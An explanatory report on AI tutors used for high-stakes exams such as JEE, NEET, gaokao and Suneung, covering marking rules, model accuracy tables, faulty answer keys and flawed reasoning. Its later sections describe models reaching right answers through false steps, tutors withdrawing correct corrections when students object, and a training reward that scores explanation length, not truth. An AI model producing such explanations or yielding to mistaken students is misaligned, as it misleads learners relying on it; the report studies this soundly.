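# Safety risks of AI tutors for high-stakes exam preparation

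## Competitive exams and the AI tutors students use for them

An AI tutor is any system built on a language model that a student asks to explain, solve or check study questions. This includes both ChatGPT and apps that coaching companies sell for a particular exam. A high-stakes exam is one whose score or rank largely decides admission to a school, university or profession. Students now use AI tutors to prepare for these exams. The two main risks are that they learn something false and that they miss the practice of doing the work themselves.

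Other students face both risks too, but a teacher will usually, eventually, correct a mistake they pick up while doing ordinary homework. An exam candidate who studies mostly alone may not find out about the mistake until the score arrives.

### The exams

Engineering candidates in India sit the Joint Entrance Examination (JEE) in two stages. The first, JEE Main, is used for admission to the National Institutes of Technology and a range of other publicly funded colleges, and it also determines who may sit the second, JEE Advanced. The National Testing Agency, a government-founded body, held JEE Main in January and again in April 2026, and candidates who sat both kept the better score. *JEE Mains 2026 Result Statistics* (Dahima, 2026), a page from the coaching company Physics Wallah, puts January attendance at 1,304,653. NDTV reported 1,034,330 for the April engineering paper. Some candidates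 are counted in both figures, so adding them would overstate the total.

The marking rules come from the National Testing Agency's *Information Bulletin* (2025). The engineering paper lasts three hours and has 75 questions, 25 each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In each subject, 20 questions are multiple choice and five ask the candidate to type in a whole number. A right answer earns four marks, a blank scores zero, and a wrong answer loses one mark, a rule known as negative marking. The maximum score is 300. If two candidates tie on their total and on all three subject scores, wrong answers count again, because the agency gives the higher rank to the one with the smaller proportion of wrong answers to right ones.

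Only about the top 250,000 candidates in JEE Main may take JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the 23 Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). According to the official brochure, IIT Roorkee's *JEE (Advanced) 2026* (2026), candidates must take two three-hour papers on the same day and may attempt the exam at most twice, in consecutive years. The brochure also says that some questions may carry negative marks, but candidates learn the exact marking scheme only from the instructions in the exam itself.

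The scheme can be harsh on a candidate who is partly right. One section of the official question paper, JEE (Advanced) Paper 1 (2026), had four questions on which any number of the four options could be correct. A coaching firm's copy, *JEE (Advanced)-2026 (Paper-1)* (2026), gives the full marking rule. A candidate who chose all the correct options and no others got four marks, one who chose only some of them got one to three, and one who included any wrong option lost a mark. If two options were correct, a candidate who recognised both but also believed a third was correct scored minus one instead of four.

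According to the JEE (Advanced) results release (2026), 179,694 people sat both papers and 56,880 qualified. Qualifying does not guarantee a seat. The IITs allotted 17,340 seats in 2023, according to Careers360's *How Many Students Appeared In JEE Advanced*. If the number is still near that, there is about one seat for every ten people who sit JEE Advanced and one for every 75 who sat JEE Main in January.

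Medicine has a single exam, the National Eligibility cum Entrance Test (NEET), which also covers dentistry and India's traditional systems of medicine. The National Testing Agency's *Information Bulletin NEET (UG)-2026* (2026) describes a pen-and-paper test of 180 questions in 180 minutes, half of them in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, with one correct or best answer. As in JEE Main, a correct answer gets four marks, a wrong answer loses one and a blank gets zero, so the maximum is 720. The agency calls all 180 questions compulsory, which is a little misleading because candidates can leave questions blank without losing marks.

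The agency cancelled the May 3, 2026 sitting nine days later, amid allegations of a leaked paper, and held the exam again on June 21. It kept the marking scheme, as NDTV reported, and gave candidates 15 extra minutes. The Hitavada's *Over 2.7 lakh candidates skipped NEET-UG re-test* (a lakh is 100,000) reports 2.2 million candidates at the first sitting and 1,999,895 at the second, of whom 1.12 million qualified. Motion, another coaching company, counts somewhat more than 100,000 places on the main medical degree and 28,088 in dentistry. So roughly ten people qualified for each place on the medical degree.

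China's gaokao, the national college entrance exam, is much bigger than any of these. The Ministry of Education counted 13.35 million registrations in 2025. Universities admit about five million bachelor's students a year and vocational colleges admit slightly more, so most candidates can study somewhere, and they compete over which institution they get into. In most provinces the exam carries 750 marks: 150 each for Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language, and 300 for three further subjects chosen by the student within limits.

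The gaokao differs from the Indian exams in two ways. Much of it asks for essays or written working, with credit for correct steps, and it has no negative marking. Even on mathematics questions with several correct options, a candidate who selects a wrong one scores zero, with no further deduction. A gaokao candidate who answers from a false belief therefore loses only the marks for that question, while a JEE Main or NEET candidate loses those marks plus one more. But gaokao candidates have to show their reasoning, so a faulty method learned from a tutor can lose them marks even when the final answer is right.

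### What students are using

Most students who ask an AI about a physics problem probably use a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or China's DeepSeek. They type in or photograph the question and get a worked solution within seconds. These products are not designed around a particular syllabus or marking scheme. By default they do what the user asks, so a student who asks for the answer normally gets it.

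Several chatbots also have a study mode, which makes the chatbot ask questions and give hints before it gives a solution. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google offers a similar setting in Gemini called Guided Learning. OpenAI said at launch that its study mode consisted of special written instructions to the model. A study mode of this kind changes how much of the work the student does, but there is no obvious reason for it to change how often the chemistry is wrong. The student can also switch it off.

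Exam companies also sell their own AI tutors. Some combine another developer's general model with the company's own question bank and lessons. Others use a model that the company trained, as PhysicsWallah has done for JEE mathematics. JEET AI, whose founder also runs the Indian education company Extramarks, is a recent example. In a sponsored press release, JEET AI (2026) offered JEE courses in Hindi from ₹1,499 a month, with NEET courses and more languages to follow. The company describes a tutor that teaches on a virtual board, pauses to test the student and adapts its explanations, and it calls this the first AI tutor in India that truly teaches. The release is good evidence of the price and of what the company claims, but it isn't evidence that the product works, because it gives no error rate and doesn't compare students who used the product with students who didn't.

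A tutor made for JEE might make fewer mistakes on JEE questions than a general chatbot does. A company with thousands of checked solutions can have its tutor look up the right one, which should help with any question similar to one already in its collection. For a new question, the student depends on the underlying model, and buyers often can't tell which model that is.

### How many students use them

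The best figures come from the United States. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025 with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. It found that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork and 43% for help with maths problems. When asked how much of their schoolwork they did with a chatbot's help, 10% said all or most, 21% some and 23% a little.

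Teenagers' use of chatbots for schoolwork has grown quickly, though the exact rate is hard to determine. Earlier Pew surveys found that 13% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The 2025 survey found 54%, but it asked about chatbots in general rather than only ChatGPT. Some of the increase must come from the broader question.

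About half of all the teenagers surveyed said that chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful for completing their schoolwork, and only 3% said they had been of little or no help. About a third thought today's AI would do better than a professional at teaching someone a skill, and about a quarter thought it would do worse. Teaching was the only one of six jobs in the survey on which more teenagers favoured the AI than the human. These answers measure how much the teenagers trusted AI and how helpful they found it for completing schoolwork, rather than how much they learned. A student who unknowingly handed in a chatbot's wrong solution would presumably also call the chatbot helpful.

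There seems to be no comparable public survey of JEE and NEET candidates. The American numbers are a poor substitute because Indian candidates are mostly at the top of that age range or past it, many attend coaching classes with teachers on hand, and the problems they practise are much harder than average homework. Any of these differences could raise or lower usage. Coaching companies are spending money on AI tutors, which suggests they expect demand but doesn't show how many candidates use one, or for what. The survey's "ever used" figures are also weak evidence of dependence in any country, because they count a student who tried a chatbot once the same as one who opens it every evening.

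### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the student's question and the text generated so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model until it predicts huge amounts of existing text well, then train it further on its own answers, rewarding the ones that people or automatic checks rate highly.

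Current models usually work through a problem at length before giving the answer that the student sees, and many can run calculations in code or search the web. These steps make answers noticeably more accurate, but errors can still come from the working, from how the model sets up a calculation, or from a web page it finds.

A short physics problem shows what this looks like from the student's side. Someone throws a ball straight up at 20 metres per second from the top of a 25-metre tower. How long does the ball take to reach the ground if gravity is 10 metres per second squared? The correct equation is t² − 4t − 5 = 0, and the answer is 5 seconds. If the model gets one sign wrong at the start and treats the throw as downward, the equation becomes t² + 4t − 5 = 0. This also factorises neatly, every later step is valid algebra, and the answer is 1 second. An examiner could easily include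 that as one of the wrong options.

The wording doesn't reveal the mistake. The model has learned the style of worked solutions, including words like "substituting" and "therefore", from many examples, and people write in that style whether or not they have made a mistake. Once the wrong sign is in the text, the model also uses it to predict the rest, so the remaining lines tend to agree with it. A student who stops to think will see that 1 second is impossible, because the ball needs 2 seconds just to reach its highest point. But seeing this takes some understanding of the physics, and a student who had it might not have asked for help.

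AI tutors can also repeat mistakes that people have published. Careers360's *JEE Main 2026 Marks Calculation*, an article on an Indian education site, tells candidates that the numerical questions carry no negative marking. In fact, the National Testing Agency deducts a mark for a wrong answer on those questions, as it does on the others. The article is specific and mostly correct, so a reader would believe it. If a chatbot found that page in a web search, it could give a student the same false rule. The student might then guess at every numerical question he couldn't solve and lose a mark nearly every time.

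### Two ways to lose

A confidently wrong explanation contains an error and gives the student no sign of doubt. It lowers the student's exam score only if the student misses the error, remembers the false idea, meets a question that depends on it, and confidently marks a wrong option where an unsure candidate might have left a blank. In JEE Main and NEET, marking a wrong option scores one mark less than leaving the question blank and five less than marking the right one.

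The second harm can occur even when the AI's solutions are correct. In homework outsourcing, a student has AI complete an assignment and so skips the practice. NEET allows one minute per question and JEE Main allows 2.4, with no phone in the room, and reading good solutions is not practice at solving problems at that speed. Some of the 10% of American teenagers who do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot are probably missing this practice, though the survey doesn't distinguish those who copy answers from those who ask for a hint and then work alone.

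Both harms can involve overreliance, which means using AI output without checking it or in place of work the student needs to do to learn. But the same fix may not work for both. A more accurate tutor teaches fewer false things, but it also gives a tired student one less reason to attempt the problem first.

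## How often AI models get exam questions wrong

A model's error rate is the share of questions on which its final answer is wrong. In 2026, error rates on exam questions range from roughly zero for the strongest models to about one in five for the weakest models students might plausibly use. A right answer can still come with a bad explanation, which the error rate doesn't count.

In 2023 Arora, Singh and Mausam published JEEBench, a set of 515 questions from past JEE Advanced papers. GPT-4, the best model they tested, scored below 40%. That result is too old to describe any tutor on sale today.

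### Small models on JEE and NEET

The most detailed scores on the Indian exams come from PhysicsWallah, a company that sells preparation for them. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the company's JEE mathematics model. The researchers took GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download, and trained it further on the company's own question bank. They then tested the new model against the original GPT-OSS-20B and six other small or cheap models. Each model answered every question four times, and its score is the average.

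The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of the eight models, and the lowest and highest score among all eight.

| Exam and subject | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Aryabhata 2 | GPT-5 Nano | Range, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JEE Main 2026 (January)** | 557 | 96 | 93 | 82 | 82–97 |
| Mathematics | 217 | 96 | 96 | 88 | 88–98 |
| Physics | 169 | 98 | 94 | 79 | 79–98 |
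| Chemistry | 171 | 95 | 88 | 76 | 76–96 |
| **JEE Main 2025** | 1,254 | 87 | 88 | 79 | 79–88 |
| Mathematics | 475 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 91–96 |
| Physics | 435 | 80 | 84 | 75 | 73–84 |
| Chemistry | 344 | 84 | 82 | 62 | 62–84 |
| **JEE Advanced 2025** | 63 | 97 | 87 | 84 | 77–97 |
| Mathematics | 29 | 100 | 93 | 98 | 88–100 |
| Physics | 12 | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50–92 |
| Chemistry | 22 | 95 | 86 | 70 | 70–95 |
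| **NEET 2025** | 150 | 90 | 85 | 82 | 81–90 |
| Biology | 84 | 85 | 81 | 78 | 75–85 |
| Physics | 33 | 100 | 97 | 95 | 91–100 |
| Chemistry | 33 | 94 | 82 | 80 | 80–94 |

On JEE Main 2026, seven of the eight models scored between 92% and 97%. GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, scored 82%. If a student asked 30 such questions in an evening, Aryabhata 2 would get about two wrong and GPT-5 Nano five or six.

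All eight models got between 75% and 85% of the questions right in biology, which makes up half of NEET, but at least 91% in physics on the same paper. PhysicsWallah hadn't trained Aryabhata 2 on any biology, but that can't explain the other seven models' lower biology scores. My best guess is that the models do worse because much of NEET biology tests exact facts from the school textbook, and careful working can't correct a fact that the model has wrong.

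Some rows deserve little weight. The JEE Advanced physics set has only 12 questions, so each is worth about eight percentage points, and the gap between 50% and 92% is about five questions.

All eight models did worse on the 2025 JEE Main questions than on the 2026 ones, by 12 points in the case of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Rastogi and colleagues don't explain the gap. Memorisation should have the opposite effect, because older questions have had longer to end up in training data. The 2025 questions may have been harder, or their answer key may have been less accurate. Either way, the choice of year changes the error rate about as much as the choice between most of these models.

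Exam-specific training made Aryabhata 2, a small AI tutor, more accurate than the model it was built from on all four exams. The gain was eight or nine points on JEE Main 2025 and JEE Advanced 2025, but only half a point on JEE Main 2026, the newest exam, where five of the seven general models beat it.

### The strongest models

Those eight models are all well behind the best available now. South Korea's college entrance exam, the Suneung, took place on November 19, 2026, and people began giving its questions to current models within hours.

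In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) tested three AI products on 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on a paid plan, got all 74 right. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 71 right, answered one geometry question wrongly and left two questions blank. The free version of ChatGPT got all the English questions right but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions.

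ChatGPT's result is better than it looks, because only two of its mathematics answers were wrong and it labelled another 12 as unconfirmed. A student can check an answer marked "unconfirmed", for example by asking a teacher. The two wrong answers are more serious because they had no such label, and they made up about 6% of the answers that ChatGPT committed to. This was a newspaper reporter's informal trial, with different settings for each product, so it can't be used to rank the companies, but it fairly represents what a student with a free account might have seen that evening.

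A student developer at Soonchunhyang University ran a much broader test, covering every elective and 17 science and social studies subjects. *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 450 out of 450, without search or a calculator. Claude Opus 5.5 lost less than a mark. The Chinese models scored between 433 and 438, and four Korean models scored between 353 (78%) and 415.

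박 (2026) reports in *AI가 만점 받는 시험평가 방식 전면개편해야* that a Chungnam National University laboratory found year-old models could already get full marks in mathematics on the previous Suneung.

The gaokao is harder to score because so much of it is written work. For *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 had two experienced teachers blind-mark eight models' answers. The newspaper had pieced the exam papers together from versions circulating online. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 shared the top total on the physics track, 708 out of 750. Models could lose marks for reasons other than wrong answers, so the missing 42 marks don't amount to a 6% error rate. The best essay lost a mark for length and two for a weak ending, and Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on the final mathematics problem because it used a symbol from university mathematics.

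The teachers also found that some models skipped steps or reached the right answer by methods outside the syllabus. Those answers count as correct in an error rate, but a gaokao marker may not give them full marks.

The Chinese technology site 智东西 got a higher mathematics score from a different product, Tencent's assistant Yuanbao. Its article *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) reports 150 out of 150 in mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese. The article is largely about Yuanbao, so it warrants some caution, but nothing in it looks inconsistent with the other results.

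Harder problems can show differences between models that all get full marks on an exam. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from research physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. Each model attempted the set only once, so differences of a few problems mean little.

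The Korean student also tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap current model. It earned 96% of the marks on the Suneung but solved 54% of the research problems. A cheap model can therefore be far weaker than the best one and still get nearly every ordinary exam question right, so the table of JEE and NEET scores probably overstates how often today's cheap models fail.

GLM 5.3 also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, a more complex version of the falling-ball mistake.

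### Why students may not get the strongest model

Cost is the main reason. A provider pays for every token that a model reads or generates, and stronger models tend to cost more per token. PhysicsWallah's online classes produce millions of student questions, and Rastogi and colleagues judge larger models too expensive to answer them all. Much of their paper is about the length of answers rather than their accuracy. Aryabhata 2 used about 2,100 tokens per exam answer, compared with about 5,300 for the model it was developed from.

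The budget for answering each question is small. At JEET AI's price of ₹1,499 a month, a student who asks 30 questions a day pays about ₹1.70 (roughly two US cents) per question, which also has to cover lessons, staff and marketing.

AI models can differ widely in cost. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests AI on whole physics research projects, reports an average cost per task of $26.91 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting and $0.41 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. An exam question takes far less work, so both would cost a tiny fraction of that, but a 66-fold difference will still matter to a company answering millions of questions.

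A company can also save money by keeping the same model but having it reason less. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $10.35 per task at its highest effort setting and $2.79 at the next one down. A student would have no easy way to tell that the company had lowered the setting.

Cheaper models don't always save much money, though. On the problems that Chandra and colleagues set, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $1.90 per problem, only 18% less than GPT-6 Astra at $2.33, because it used 16 times as many tokens. It also solved 15 fewer problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was much cheaper, at $0.75 per problem. It is unclear whether these cost differences hold for routine JEE questions, since a small model may need fewer attempts at easy ones.

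A product's name therefore reveals little about its accuracy. For the Korean-language paper of the 2026 Suneung, *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다* (김, 2026) reports a score of 76 for ChatGPT, while a headline in ZDNet Korea, the site that covered the student's test, reports 100 with the Astra model and 83 with Luna. Students who hear that ChatGPT got full marks may open the free version and get results closer to the 76-point score.

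### Diagrams, chemistry and language

The JEE and NEET scores exclude every question that needs a diagram, because Rastogi and colleagues tested only text. JEE Main has the same number of questions in each subject, but their 2025 set has 475 in mathematics and only 344 in chemistry, so at least 131 chemistry questions, more than a quarter, are missing. Many chemistry questions include drawn molecules, and a student is quite likely to want help with those questions.

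In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 university physics questions that nobody could solve without the accompanying diagram. They collected three answers per question from AI models in late 2025 and marked them by hand. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96% in quantum mechanics. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 94% to 96% in all three subjects. The older GPT-4o and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81% and 83% in mechanics.

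One mechanics question showed a horizontal force pushing on a block on a slope. The two weaker models sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, as it usually is in such problems, so their answers were wrong even when their algebra was correct. Elsewhere in the study, earlier models misread the diagram in a circuit problem, put resistors on the wrong branches, and got 12% to 15% of the marks. Both kinds of question are common in JEE physics.

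A year later, the strongest models seem to have overcome this problem. The Korean student attached pictures and graphs as images, and two models still scored full marks. Free products can still struggle. In the test by Jung, Perplexity left blank two questions that needed a chart and a function graph, which it couldn't recover from the uploaded file. A blank is at least safer for a student than a wrong answer. None of these tests used phone photos of printed pages with shadows and pencil marks over the figures, which students often send. I expect error rates to be somewhat higher for such photos, but how much higher is unknown.

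AI models struggle with chemistry even when the questions have no drawings. All eight models in the PhysicsWallah test scored lower in chemistry than in mathematics on both JEE Main sets. On the 2025 set, GPT-5 Nano scored 94% in mathematics and 62% in chemistry. PhysicsWallah noticed the weakness in its starting model and gave chemistry extra weight in training. This raised the model's chemistry score from 69% to 82% on the 2025 questions, but the score stayed at about 88% on the 2026 questions.

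Many candidates study in Hindi or another Indian language, but models learn mostly from English text. *IndicEval* (Bharti, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on JEE and NEET questions in both English and Hindi. It gives full results for two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3-70B, both now old. The scores below are for prompts that asked the model to work step by step, which most current models do without being asked.

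| Exam and subject | Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Hindi | Llama 3-70B, English | Llama 3-70B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEE physics | 76 | 77 | 69 | 64 |
| JEE chemistry | 76 | 71 | 68 | 61 |
| NEET physics | 81 | 83 | 64 | 78 |
| NEET chemistry | 94 | 84 | 77 | 71 |
| NEET biology | 91 | 91 | 83 | 69 |

Both models scored lower in Hindi than in English in chemistry, and Llama scored much lower in biology. Physics showed no clear pattern. Llama scored 14 points higher in Hindi on NEET physics, but that set had only 42 questions. Without the step-by-step instruction, Gemini scored 70% in English and 44% in Hindi on NEET chemistry, so working through the problems closed much of the gap.

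The paper has some problems. Its largest reported gain from step-by-step prompting, 27 points for Gemini in Hindi chemistry, comes from subtracting a NEET score from a JEE score. Some percentages are also impossible given the question counts it lists. For example, no number of right answers to 95 physics questions gives 75.93%, even averaged over three runs. I would conclude only that Hindi raised the error rate in chemistry for two older models. The gap could be quite different in a 2026 model, and a JEE course taught in Hindi ought to come with a measurement of it.

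### Wrong answer keys

Every score cited so far depends on an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. For example, Lalitha (2026), in *Re-NEET blunders*, reports that two of the 45 physics questions in the June 2026 NEET re-exam were faulty. One asked for a reading from vernier callipers, a measuring instrument, and all four options were wrong. The other, on electromagnetic waves, had two right options. Under the National Testing Agency's rules, every candidate gets four marks when no option is correct.

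A model gets no such courtesy in a benchmark. If the key lists a wrong option, the test counts a correct answer as an error. Suppose a model is truly wrong on a share *e* of the questions, and the key is wrong on a share *k*. If the model never happens to agree with a wrong key, the measured error rate is

k + (1 − k) × e

Mistakes in an answer key distort the measured error rate more for accurate models than for weak ones. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, a model with a true error rate of 20% appears to have one of about 22%, which is a minor difference. A model with a true error rate of 1% appears to have one of about 4%, and three-quarters of its apparent errors are mistakes in the key.

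Rastogi and colleagues also found some wrong answers in PhysicsWallah's own question bank, among the 1.36 million questions left after broken and incomplete ones were removed. They had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempt each question, and kept those where its answer matched the key. If it didn't match, the model got four more tries, then 16 more. For about 8% of the questions, or some 110,000, the model's answer never matched the key.

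The key's true error rate could be above or below 8%. Some of the questions in that 8% were probably just too hard for GPT-OSS-120B, which got 14% of the JEE Main 2025 questions wrong, so the true rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because a model with up to 21 tries at a four-option question can easily match a wrong key by luck, and then the wrong answer stays in.

The company dropped the unmatched questions from its training data, but its paper doesn't discuss whether students still see them. If a tutor looks up stored solutions, a wrong answer key could reach every student who asks that question.

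In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere, measured how much benchmark errors can distort a score. They took six physics benchmarks on which strong models seemed to do badly, ranging from undergraduate exercises to research-level questions, and had specialists check the questions, answer keys and marking. They repaired or removed faulty questions. The table gives average scores over four attempts, except for the uncorrected CritPt score, which is averaged over five.

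| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol, original | GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected | Claude Fable 5, corrected | Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 27 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13 | 95 | 85 | 88 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83 | 92 | 88 | 91 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47 | 79 | 76 | 65 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61 | 87 | 85 | 78 |
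| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32 | 88 | 78 | 55 |

The specialists traced only 19 of 308 faults to mistakes by the model. They traced another 194 to the question or the answer key, and 95 to the marking. For example, one PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls. The model answered P/(3√6), and the marking program gave it zero even though this equals the key's answer, √6P/18.

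Only some of these increases came from more right answers. On PRISM-Physics the number rose from 13 in 100 to about 70 in 74, because the original marking had been so poor. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 95 right answers before the correction and 91 after it, and the percentage rose because the specialists had removed 86 questions as faulty. They may well have been right to remove them, but for HLE-Physics and three of the other benchmarks, they checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. Corrections of this kind raise scores and almost never lower them, because a question on which the model and the key shared the same mistake would stay in and count as correct.

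Even by the corrected scores, GPT-5.6 Sol got 5% to 21% of questions wrong, though most of the questions were harder than those in a JEE paper. Smaller models did much worse. Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, scored only 39% on the corrected HLE-Physics.

Some of the remaining mistakes are ones that students also make. On a question about light passing through two slits, GPT-5.6 Sol used a wavelength it had been instructed to exclude, on all four attempts. Other mistakes appeared in only some attempts. The model solved 91% of the corrected HLE-Physics questions at least once in four attempts, but averaged only 79% per attempt. The 79% is the relevant figure for students, who usually ask once. Asking the same question again in a new chat is an easy check, though it wouldn't have caught the wavelength mistake.

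Human experts also make mistakes, even in work they had time to check, though these studies don't measure how often coaching teachers get students' questions wrong. When Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra's answers, it seemed to have missed several problems besides the one it actually got wrong. In each of those cases, the physicist who had supplied the problem found a subtle error in their own solution, and the model's answer was right. The NEET re-exam's setters also let two faulty questions through. So when a strong model disagrees with a coaching company's printed answer key, the key may be wrong.

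## Faulty explanations, feedback and agreement with students' mistakes

Students who ask for an explanation mostly want to be able to do the next question, and an explanation that reaches the right answer through a false step won't help them do that. An AI tutor can also mark a student's work incorrectly, or correct a mistake and then withdraw the correction when the student objects.

### A right answer from a false rule

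Take the ball from the earlier example, thrown straight up at 20 metres per second from the top of a 25-metre tower. This time the question is how fast the ball is moving when it hits the ground, and the options are 10, 20, 30 and 40 m/s. Suppose a tutor explains that gravity speeds up a moving object, so the acceleration is +10 in the direction of motion. The ball starts at 20 m/s and ends up 25 metres away, so

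v² = 20² + 2 × 10 × 25 = 900

and v is 30 m/s.

The answer is right, but the rule about gravity is false. Gravity pulls downwards, so it slows the ball for 2 seconds, stops it 20 metres above the tower, and then speeds it up. A correct solution takes upwards as positive, which makes the acceleration −10 and the displacement −25. The two minus signs cancel, so a tutor that leaves out both still gets 900.

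The student has now seen the false rule work. If the next question is how long the ball is in the air, the rule gives (30 − 20) ÷ 10 = 1 second instead of 5. If the question is how high the ball goes, the rule gives no answer, because a ball that gravity only speeds up would never stop rising.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 131 flaws like this from a small model's correct answers to competition mathematics problems and sorted them into six types. The ball example belongs to the type they call outcome irrelevance, where the error doesn't affect the final answer (15 cases). In the most common type (34 cases), the model took a step without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In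 21 cases the model tested a few numbers and declared a general rule, and in 18 it made an unproven assumption that happened to be true.

The last 21 were "miracle steps", where the working leads nowhere and the correct answer suddenly appears. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised some answers, so they made it answer without showing any working. For 83% of the problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses, compared with 63% for the other types. That fits memorisation but doesn't prove it. Past JEE and NEET papers and their answers are widely available online, so students who practise on them may see more miracle steps than these figures suggest.

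### How often a right answer hides a mistake

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of reasoning errors in strong models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 very hard physics questions, and the researchers checked every solution for its first false step. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a reasoning error.

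That figure is fairly uncertain. Physicists labelled most of the solutions and AI models labelled all of them, and in about a fifth of cases the two sets of labels disagreed on whether there was an error. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 disagreements. The definition is also strict, since any false claim counts, even a harmless one. The models got only 65% of these questions right, far below their usual scores on school exams, so the rate for JEE questions is probably lower.

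Other measurements are higher, but they come from weaker models or unusual questions. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers from three small models, all now old. That percentage depends on the paper's cutoff, which counts reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on a quality scale. Mang and colleagues tested larger models on 32 problems and found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They picked those problems because their own small model never solved them with sound reasoning, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions.

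There seems to be no published rate of faulty explanations for JEE or NEET questions, although there are examples. *mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) shows OpenAI's o3 working on a JEE Advanced question about light passing through glass. The algebra is fine, but the model assumes that the glass has the same thickness throughout when the figure clearly shows wedges.

How well an explanation is written does not show whether its reasoning is sound. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a test of 38 models on a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage added to the questions. The passage cut accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the explanations stayed just as coherent and the models repeated their answers just as consistently. A student who asked again would often have got the same wrong answer.

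Asking a tutor to check its own solution may not help much either. When Mukherjee and Ghosh had GPT-5 look for errors in its wrong solutions and then fix the ones it found, it fixed only 5.2%. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may well do better.

### What the training rewards

Aryabhata 2, the PhysicsWallah model, shows how training can leave false steps in place. Rastogi and colleagues published the full formula for its reward, the score that training tries to raise:

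R = R_accuracy × R_format

For each practice question, the model writes a group of 8 to 128 answers, and the software scores them all. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average.

R_accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. A multiple-choice answer with the right value but no matching option label gets 0.5.

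R_format depends only on the number of characters. The software splits the output into the model's working and the explanation meant for the student. If the explanation has *c* characters and makes up a share *ρ* of the whole output, then

R_format = S_len(c) × S_ratio(ρ)

- **S_len** is 0 for an explanation under 100 characters, 0.6 from 100 to 249, 0.8 from 250 to 499, and 1 from 500 upwards.
- **S_ratio** is 1 if *ρ* is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range it is *ρ*/0.3, and above it (1 − *ρ*)/0.3.

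The company added the second term, the format term, because in early experiments that rewarded accuracy alone, the model often gave the right answer without explaining enough for a student. The format term rewards a longer explanation, but neither term checks whether the explanation is true.

Suppose the model writes 900 characters of working and then a 600-character explanation of the ball problem that uses the false rule about gravity. The answer is right, the explanation is long enough and *ρ* is 0.4, so the reward is the maximum of 1. If it instead writes 1,260 characters of working and a correct 240-character explanation, S_len is 0.6, *ρ* is 0.16 and S_ratio is about 0.53. The reward is then 0.32, about a third of the reward for the false explanation.

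This reward still improves reasoning indirectly, because most false steps lead to a wrong answer, which scores zero. But it can't discourage false steps that lead to the right answer.

The accuracy term also has a smaller flaw. It accepts typed numerical answers within 1% or 0.01 of the key, whichever is larger, so any two positive numbers below 0.01 count as equal. For example, an answer of 0.009 would match a key of 0.00002. This won't matter for JEE Main, which asks for whole numbers, but chemistry exercises often ask for equilibrium constants below 0.01.

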